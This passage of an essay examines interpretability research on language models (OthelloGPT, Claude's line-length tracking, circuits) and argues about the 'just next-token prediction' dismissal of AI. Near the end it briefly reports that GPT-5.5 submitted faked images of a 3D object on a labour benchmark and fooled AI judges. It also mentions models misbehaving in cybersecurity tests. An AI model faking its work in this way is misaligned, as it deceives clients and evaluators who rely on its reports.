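Li and colleagues then trained probes, small separate programs that predict what is on each square of the board from the model's activations. The best probe got about 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, while similar probes of an untrained model got about 26 per cent wrong. When they changed the activations so that the probe reported one disc as flipped, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to a crow that calls out legal moves in a game. Someone looks at its perch, finds two sorts of seeds arranged to match the current position in the game, and concludes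 that the crow has been keeping track of the board.

As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, these probes were small neural networks themselves, so they might have worked out the board from a record of the moves. Simpler linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, had been wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares.

Li and colleagues had asked whether each square was black, white or empty. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the model instead represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes worked well with those categories. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, used the same kind of probe to edit the model's internal board, and the model almost always responded with moves that were legal in the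 new position. These edits are fairly strong evidence that the internal board causes the model's predictions, although Krakauer and colleagues wrote that there was only weak evidence for this.

The model's method for working out the board is less tidy. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a model that first updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves. A 2024 interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, proposed that both stages consist of many narrow rules. One such rule is that if someone plays A4 when B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors. In the second stage, individual units in three of the later layers very accurately recognise about three-quarters of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal. The report's evidence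 does not rule out that the model has also learned a single compact algorithm.

One commenter on the report objected that a short program for checking legal moves would also look like a long series of local checks to someone watching the processor. In a neural network, many of these checks happen at once, which hides the order in the program. Another pointed out that the model has only eight layers, while a game can last 60 moves, so it cannot update the board one move at a time and may have to use shortcuts.

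Krakauer and colleagues cite the bag of heuristics as a reason to doubt that the model's description of the game is compact. But the narrow rules explain how the model arrives at its representation of the board, and the edits show that this representation then determines its moves. Pressure is similarly a useful variable for a gas, even though it results from a vast number of untidy collisions. Someone who knows only the correct position still can't predict the model's rare illegal moves, which the interim report suggests may occur in unusual positions that the narrow rules handle badly.

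### How Claude finds the end of a line

Othello-GPT and the addition network are small, and each performs a single task. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Scott Alexander used this research, which is about line breaks, to argue against the "just" claim.

Many documents have a maximum line length. A language model receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to estimate how many characters are in the current line, how long the lines are and whether the next word will fit. In one test, the limit was 50 characters, the line had reached 42, and the next word, "aluminum" with its full stop, needed another ten. Claude correctly started a new line.

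Gurnee and colleagues averaged Claude's activations for each character position from 1 to 150. They found that the 150 averages lie close to a twisting curve and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation between them. If the positions lay along a straight line, the model would have trouble keeping them far enough apart. Giving each position its own dimension would use too many dimensions.

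Claude represents the line's length on a similar curve. Certain attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that the curves align when the end of the line is near. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can do so together. Claude then combines this estimate of the remaining characters with the length of the likely next word.

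When Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions, Claude became much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly any worse at predicting other tokens. Replacing the activations for 42 characters with the averages for other positions could change whether Claude started a new line.

They also used the mechanism to create an illusion. Some of the heads that help with counting also respond to "@@", which marks the start of a section in a list of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the test about aluminium, without changing the length of the line, disrupted Claude's prediction of a line break. Of the 180 pairs of characters they tried, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that had a large effect were mostly related to code. Someone who knew only that Claude predicts tokens would have had no reason to test "@@".

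As with Othello-GPT, the researchers began with the wrong concepts. They looked for the position as a single number and did not realise they had to distinguish it from the line's length. They made progress only after an automatic method sorted the activations into millions of recurring patterns, called features. Ten of these features responded to different ranges of positions. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that nobody could have discovered the curves by asking Claude about them.

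Gurnee and colleagues chose line breaks partly because Claude is good at them and because the answers are easy to check, so other tasks may be less tidy. They also left parts of this one unexplained, such as how Claude estimates the limit from several earlier lines of different lengths. For the choice of the next word, which depends on meaning, they had no description simpler than the list of features.

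### How much of a large model can such descriptions explain?

Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic researchers who wrote that a model's mechanisms can apparently be described faithfully only with "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". The graph's points are features, and its arrows show how the features influence one another. Krakauer and colleagues compare some of these mechanisms to a Rube Goldberg machine, which does a simple job in an absurdly complicated way.

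The graph's size may come partly from the method. *Circuit Tracing* traces these graphs in a "replacement model", which is easier to interpret but only approximates the original. Gurnee and colleagues add that dividing activations into features can make a simple mechanism look complicated, which they call a "complexity tax". Someone who looked only at the features would see ten separate position detectors where there is one curve. But the team found the curve by hand and knows of no general way to find such simplifications.

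Researchers also look for circuits, small sets of parts that produce a particular behaviour. Several recent results are encouraging:

- *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined language models that grade other models' answers. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, 200 connections or fewer were enough to recover nearly all of the signal behind the grade.
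- *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) found that small circuits of features account for much of how a model judges whether sentences are grammatical.
- In a network built to be easy to interpret, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found that 11 units alone gave the word "eat" 95 per cent of the probability that the whole network gave it. Without those units, the network still gave it 20 per cent of the original probability, so the circuit isn't the whole explanation.

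A circuit can be enough to produce a behaviour without explaining much about it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether a model uses the same circuit for different examples of a task, and whether that circuit is specific to the task. They studied five models with about two to four billion weights on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions.

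Circuits built from large parts, such as whole attention heads, contained mostly the same parts for every example of a task. But with one standard method of finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. For circuits built from individual units, the difference was 29 points, so these circuits were specific to their tasks. However, the units that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4 per cent of the circuit for any one example. In one model, circuits built from features had much the same problem.

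The circuit that researchers find also depends heavily on their method. Li and Subramani compared circuits made of large parts and found that two standard methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less than one method's circuits for two different tasks.

These findings are evidence against the idea that each task has its own small, stable mechanism that researchers can locate. Li and Subramani suggest that the shared parts may be general tools that a model uses for many purposes, which would fit the condition of generalisation. But the shared parts could also be like a building's electricity supply, which every office needs but which doesn't explain the work done in any of them.

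A useful variable also needn't belong to any single part of a system. A magnet's magnetisation depends on many spins, and many attention heads together produce Claude's curve for the position in a line. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises a search for such variables. In the full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers found, for each token in the vocabulary, a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Only a few of these patterns are strongly active at once, and they often correspond to words that the model is not about to write. When the researchers suppressed the patterns, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex reasoning.

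This suggests that a short list of unspoken words could describe part of a model's reasoning. The list would leave out a lot because most of the model's features lie outside these patterns. The method also misses concepts that need more than one token, and the researchers think it captures the underlying structure only approximately. None of these studies measures how much of a large model's overall behaviour a compact description can predict.

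### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A system has an emergent capability if it can do something new because of a compact internal description, as Othello-GPT may. It has emergent intelligence if it uses such descriptions to solve a broad range of problems. People often do this by analogy, changing an old idea slightly to fit a new case. Under the inverse-square law, for example, doubling the distance from a source reduces its effect to a quarter, and the law applies to gravity, electric charges and sound.

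They call this doing "more with less", whereas a system that needs a new trick for every problem does "more with more". A calculator has efficient methods for many kinds of sum but can't adapt one to a new purpose. They think language models have emergent capabilities at best, and that emergent intelligence remains unproven.

As evidence about people, Krakauer and colleagues cite an experiment in which humans and monkeys learned to pair symbols, where the correct pairs depended on a hidden context. Both could learn the context by trial and error, and their brain activity then took on a particular geometrical arrangement. A spoken explanation produced the same arrangement in people within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated anything like this in a language model.

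Anthropic's 2026 experiments come closer. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it wrote only the numbers, but its internal patterns for words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" became active. The instruction changed the model's internal state without further training. This example doesn't show that the change helped Claude solve a new kind of problem, the way the explanation helped people.

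Kilov objects that the definition would exclude most human intelligence. In one study he describes, students learned to solve a problem about planting a garden and then tried others that needed the same mathematics, such as arranging a band. Only 50 to 68 per cent succeeded, even when the researchers told them which numbers corresponded to those in the garden problem. In another study, expert bridge players had more trouble than beginners adapting to arbitrary rule changes.

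Kilov's most striking example is the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who beat an opponent 4–0 in ordinary games in 1998. A month later, they drew 3–3 when both could use computers to calculate tactics. Kilov concludes that Kasparov's advantage came mainly from calculating and recognising patterns, and that it would be absurd to deny that this was intelligence. He also thinks ideas as widely useful as the inverse-square law are rare.

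Another problem with the definition is that it includes speed and low energy use. The same language model would count as more intelligent if it ran on more efficient chips, even though it would give the same answers for the same reasons.

Krakauer and colleagues are still right that one idea that solves many problems is different from many separate tricks. But they acknowledge that any elegant method has a brute-force alternative, so even the open mathematical problems that AI has solved since they wrote don't show which kind of method it used. To find out whether a system uses one idea for many problems, researchers would have to test whether the few internal variables it uses on one problem also help it with quite different ones.

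## What does the argument prove against a dismissal of AI?

People can use Anderson against the "just" claim without knowing anything about a network's internal variables. In *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think* (2026), Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia replies to people on social media who call AI "fancy autocomplete" or "just next-token prediction". He accepts that language models predict the next token, and even that they run on sand, the source of the silicon in their chips. But he tells his readers that, by the same standard, each of them is "a wet bag of atoms". He considers this description accurate but useless, because it leaves out thoughts, memories and everything else that makes people interesting. He cites "More Is Different" for the idea that each level of complexity brings new concepts, which describe real patterns.

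### The argument in standard form

Turner writes informally, but his argument comes to this:

1. A language model predicts the next token.
2. A person is a collection of atoms that obey the laws of physics.
3. People can nevertheless think, write and do harm.
4. So a true low-level description of a system doesn't by itself show that the system cannot do, be or threaten something.
5. So "it predicts the next token" doesn't by itself show that a language model cannot do, be or threaten something.

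The premises are hard to deny, and the conclusion follows from them. The first premise is the critic's own description. The person is a counterexample to the general rule the critic relies on.

The conclusion is also weak, because step 5 would be true even of a program that printed the word "the" over and over. Such a program outputs one token after another but can do nothing of interest. The argument blocks an inference, but it doesn't establish whether any particular system has an ability, has a mind or poses a danger. Turner sometimes writes as if it proved more. He complains that the dismissal "strips away every interesting feature" of a language model, which assumes that the model has such features. He also goes too far in calling the low-level description useless. A doctor treating carbon monoxide poisoning needs to know which molecules bind to which, and someone puzzled by a model's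 spelling needs to know how it splits words into tokens.

So far the argument doesn't need Anderson, since the person is a sufficient counterexample. Anderson becomes useful when the critic replies that people are a special case because we already know they think, whereas with AI we can tell from the rule alone what the system will never do. This is a constructionist claim. Anderson showed that construction often fails in practice, so a critic who relies on it has to derive those limits from the rule.

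Turner uses the physicist Sean Carroll's definition of emergence, in which a higher-level theory has its own vocabulary but is compatible with the lower-level theory and can in principle be derived from it. He therefore doesn't need the stronger claim that such derivations are impossible even in principle. In the kind of example Carroll uses, astronomers can describe the Earth's orbit using the planet's centre of mass and velocity, without tracking its atoms.

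### Direct evidence of ability

When a dismissal denies that AI has a particular ability, people can now often test the claim instead of arguing by analogy. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and the locations of those zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge found a proof while working with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

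The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard mathematical library.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he proved is exactly the library's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

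None of these checks requires an opinion about whether Claude understands number theory.

Suppose a critic had dismissed Claude by saying that a next-token predictor could never help prove a famous open conjecture. The dismissal fails whether or not Claude is just a next-token predictor. If it is, the proof it helped with refutes the critic. If later training and added tools have made it something more, the critic's claim doesn't apply to it.

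Alpöge and Claude worked together, so the Riemann proof doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. An earlier result is better evidence on that point. According to Williams, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first time one had settled a somewhat famous problem. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that a Riemann proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields, but Williams writes that the proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet tell what new ideas it contains.

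Paid work is a broader test than mathematics. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours. The agent receives the brief and the files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5 per cent of projects.

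新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the record then rose to 4.17 per cent and, by July 2026, to 16.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent that November. This is more than 16 times the score of 13 months earlier. The models behind all these scores produce tokens, so "it's just next-token prediction" was as true in November 2026 as in October 2025 and can't explain why the first agents did so badly.

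Better models were only part of the reason for the jump to 16.1 per cent. The evaluators also gave the agents better software, in which a second agent acted as the client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it approved it or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, and the other models up to $50. Any claim about AI's effect on jobs has to be about the whole system, because that is what customers buy, although a critic could reasonably say that the network on its own still can't do the work.

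The same evidence also shows limits, as Hong's tests at Epoch AI did. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, so it still failed on most projects, and the index leaves out work that involves dealing with other people. Human judges are also still necessary. When the Center for AI Safety, one of the index's creators, tried AI judges, those judges overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one project GPT-5.5 had submitted faked pictures of a 3D object, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file and checking the shape.

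### Minds

A proof checker can settle whether a proof is correct, but no similar test can settle whether a language model is conscious. Aaronson remarks that he wouldn't know how to measure an AI's performance at tasting a fresh strawberry, as opposed to describing the taste, because the AI can always say that it tastes the strawberry.

Turner's argument doesn't help here. People and rocks are both collections of atoms, but only people have minds, so calling something "a collection of atoms" is no evidence about whether it has a mind. If "next-token predictor" is the same kind of description, it is no evidence for or against an AI having a mind.

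Going further requires a separate argument, and Grzankowski and colleagues offer one. They argue that if you had written to a pen friend all your life, you wouldn't need to see them to conclude that they had a mind. If the pen friend turned out to be a machine, it would be arbitrary to withdraw the conclusion for that reason alone. They infer that people may start by attributing mental states to a system that converses like this, and should stop if they find good evidence against it.

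They limit this to states such as knowledge, belief and desire, which on many accounts a system could have without feeling anything, and they advise more caution about consciousness. Their case therefore depends on how language models behave in conversation and on a fairly undemanding idea of belief. Someone could accept all five steps of Turner's argument and still reject both.

### Danger

Some people feel reassured about AI because they think a next-token predictor couldn't be dangerous. Turner's argument removes that reason for reassurance, but doesn't show how large the danger is. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that "it's just next-token prediction" rules out a catastrophe, and thinks the risk would otherwise be 10 per cent. Their overall estimate is 1 per cent. If Turner persuades them to give up the dismissal completely, it rises to 10 per cent. For someone equally sure of the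 dismissal who thinks the risk would otherwise be 0.1 per cent, the estimate rises from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. Both estimates increase tenfold, but they still differ by a factor of 100, and Turner's argument doesn't help to choose between them.

Ability doesn't settle the question either. Williams reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, called the Riemann hypothesis the "coal mine canary" that people had named in advance. He compared the proof to a private company announcing it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Williams also gives the opposite reading, that the skill needed for such a proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Aaronson describes another possibility, that AI surpasses people at everything and never mistreats them, either because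 such systems don't tend to or because people learn to prevent it.

People who estimate the risk need evidence about how particular systems behave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low". The company attributes the change to uncertainty raised by recent incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. It also rates the risk from automated AI research as low, because the model remained well below the level of the company's human researchers. Outsiders who disagree with these ratings can argue about the incidents and the tests, whereas a comparison between networks and bags of atoms would have been the same before and after the incidents.

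### Does the argument prove too much?

A sandpile also has properties that its individual grains lack, such as a slope, and avalanches when that slope becomes too steep. The objection is that if "more is different" showed that language models might think, it would show that sandpiles might think too.

This is a good objection to anyone who treats the slogan as evidence that AI has abilities or a mind. It doesn't affect the five steps, which give the right answer for sandpiles. Concluding that a sandpile can't bury you because it's just grains of sand would be a dangerous mistake. Our reason for believing that sandpiles can't think is that nothing they do suggests they can, and that reason doesn't depend on what they are made of. Language models at least produce behaviour that people can test.

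### Is "emergence" only a label?

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Yudkowsky complains that people use "emergence" as an explanation when it explains nothing. He writes that you can make no new predictions about any mind after hearing that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon. He does not object to saying that one thing "emerges from" another if a specific model follows, as when chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms according to quantum electrodynamics.

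He suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence and seeing whether the meaning changes. "Reasoning is an emergent product of next-token prediction" fails this test because, with or without the word, the sentence means that next-token prediction produces reasoning, and it doesn't explain how. The account of the network that adds on a circle is much better because it specifies a method that researchers could test.

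When a commenter offered superconductivity and magnetism as perfect examples of emergence, Yudkowsky replied that their absence would count too, and "that's the problem". He has a point, because the resistance of an ordinary metal also comes from the interactions of its parts. Calling both superconductivity and ordinary resistance "emergent" doesn't help anyone predict which metals will superconduct. The 1957 theory of superconductivity, in which electrons form pairs, gave physicists a way to work on that question.

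*Is Emergence Magic?*, a 2025 reply to Yudkowsky, objects that he attacked confused versions of emergence and ignored its leading defenders. Some definitions do exclude things. Many systems would fail Krakauer and colleagues' screening-off test, for example. Yudkowsky's criticism still applies to people who use the word without saying which large-scale variables they mean, as Turner does when he refers to whatever "emerges from that mechanism". The five steps don't use the word "emergence", so they are sound even if Yudkowsky is right about it.

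### Does ignorance count against both sides?

If nobody can use a network's rules to predict what it will do, nobody can use them to predict that it will destroy humanity. The argument should therefore weaken confident predictions of catastrophe as much as confident reassurance.

Anderson's argument also weakens predictions of AI disaster that rely on the rules alone. Williams recalls a hypothetical scenario from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis and it turns the solar system into computing material to do so. Anyone who had deduced from the goal alone that this must happen would have been wrong, because Claude helped to prove the hypothesis in 2026 without doing it. This doesn't guarantee that more capable systems with other goals will be safe.

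People can make forecasts without deriving them from low-level rules. Doctors predicted the course of diseases by watching patients long before anyone knew about molecules. Anderson expected scientists to study large systems directly, and people on both sides of the AI debate can do this with tests, trends and records of incidents. Such forecasts can also fail. Williams notes that expert forecasters had put the chance of AI solving another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026 at 10 per cent, and that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

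The two sides also don't need equally strong conclusions. An engineer who can't tell whether a bridge will hold has a reason to keep lorries off it, even without predicting that it will collapse, but someone who wants to open it to traffic has to show that it is safe. Similarly, a person who asks for precautions with AI needs only a risk worth taking seriously, while someone who calls them pointless needs the risk to be negligible. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify every precaution, since nobody can fully predict the effects of any new technology. People who call for a costly one still have to give evidence of a particular hazard.

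### Does it assume that networks are like brains?

Turner writes that a brain "just" passes electrical signals between cells, as Claude "just" predicts tokens. Critics may object that this comparison assumes the similarity they dispute.

The five steps would still hold if a pocket calculator replaced the person in steps 2 and 3. A calculator only switches tiny currents on and off, yet it can multiply. So "it only switches currents" doesn't imply "it can't multiply", and this is true whether or not calculators resemble brains.

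The objection succeeds against a different argument, that networks probably think because they are made of simple parts, as brains are. The weather is also made of simple parts, but that does not make it likely to think. The comparison with brains supports a conclusion about minds only if networks share whatever makes thinking possible, and people disagree about what that is.

Grzankowski and colleagues discuss a possible similarity between human memory errors and language models' mistakes. In a well-known experiment, people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", and many later remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on the list. Language models also produce plausible falsehoods that fit the surrounding ideas. The parallel is weak evidence that people and models work alike, because different mechanisms can lead to similar mistakes. Grzankowski and colleagues use it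 only to show that such mistakes don't prove an inability to reason, as they do with the question about Moses and the Ark.

### What a dismissal would need

Some low-level descriptions do rule out particular abilities. For example, an n-gram model might predict each word from the previous two. After "The key to the old cabinet" the next word should be "is", and after "The keys to the old cabinet" it should be "are". Both phrases end in "old cabinet", the only words the model uses, so it must give "is" the same probability in both cases, however much training data it has. A critic who said "it's just counting word sequences, so it can't reliably make a verb agree with a distant subject" would be right.

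This dismissal of the n-gram model works because it names a capacity and explains why any n-gram model must lack it. That explanation doesn't apply to modern language models, whose attention heads can connect a verb to a subject many words earlier. Both kinds of model predict the next token, so next-token prediction can't be the cause of the limitation.

A critic of today's models could meet the same standard. If a network's weights stopped changing in June, they can't record who won an election in November. This claim is correct but narrow, and it no longer holds for the whole system once someone adds a search engine. A critic who denies that language models are conscious could likewise defend a theory of what consciousness requires, then show that the models don't meet those requirements. The word "just" would not help defend the theory.

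Test results usually support the weaker claim that a particular model doesn't have an ability yet. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. It found a substantial improvement on tasks whose results are easy to verify, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. This finding applies to one model in September 2026, and the next model will need its own tests.
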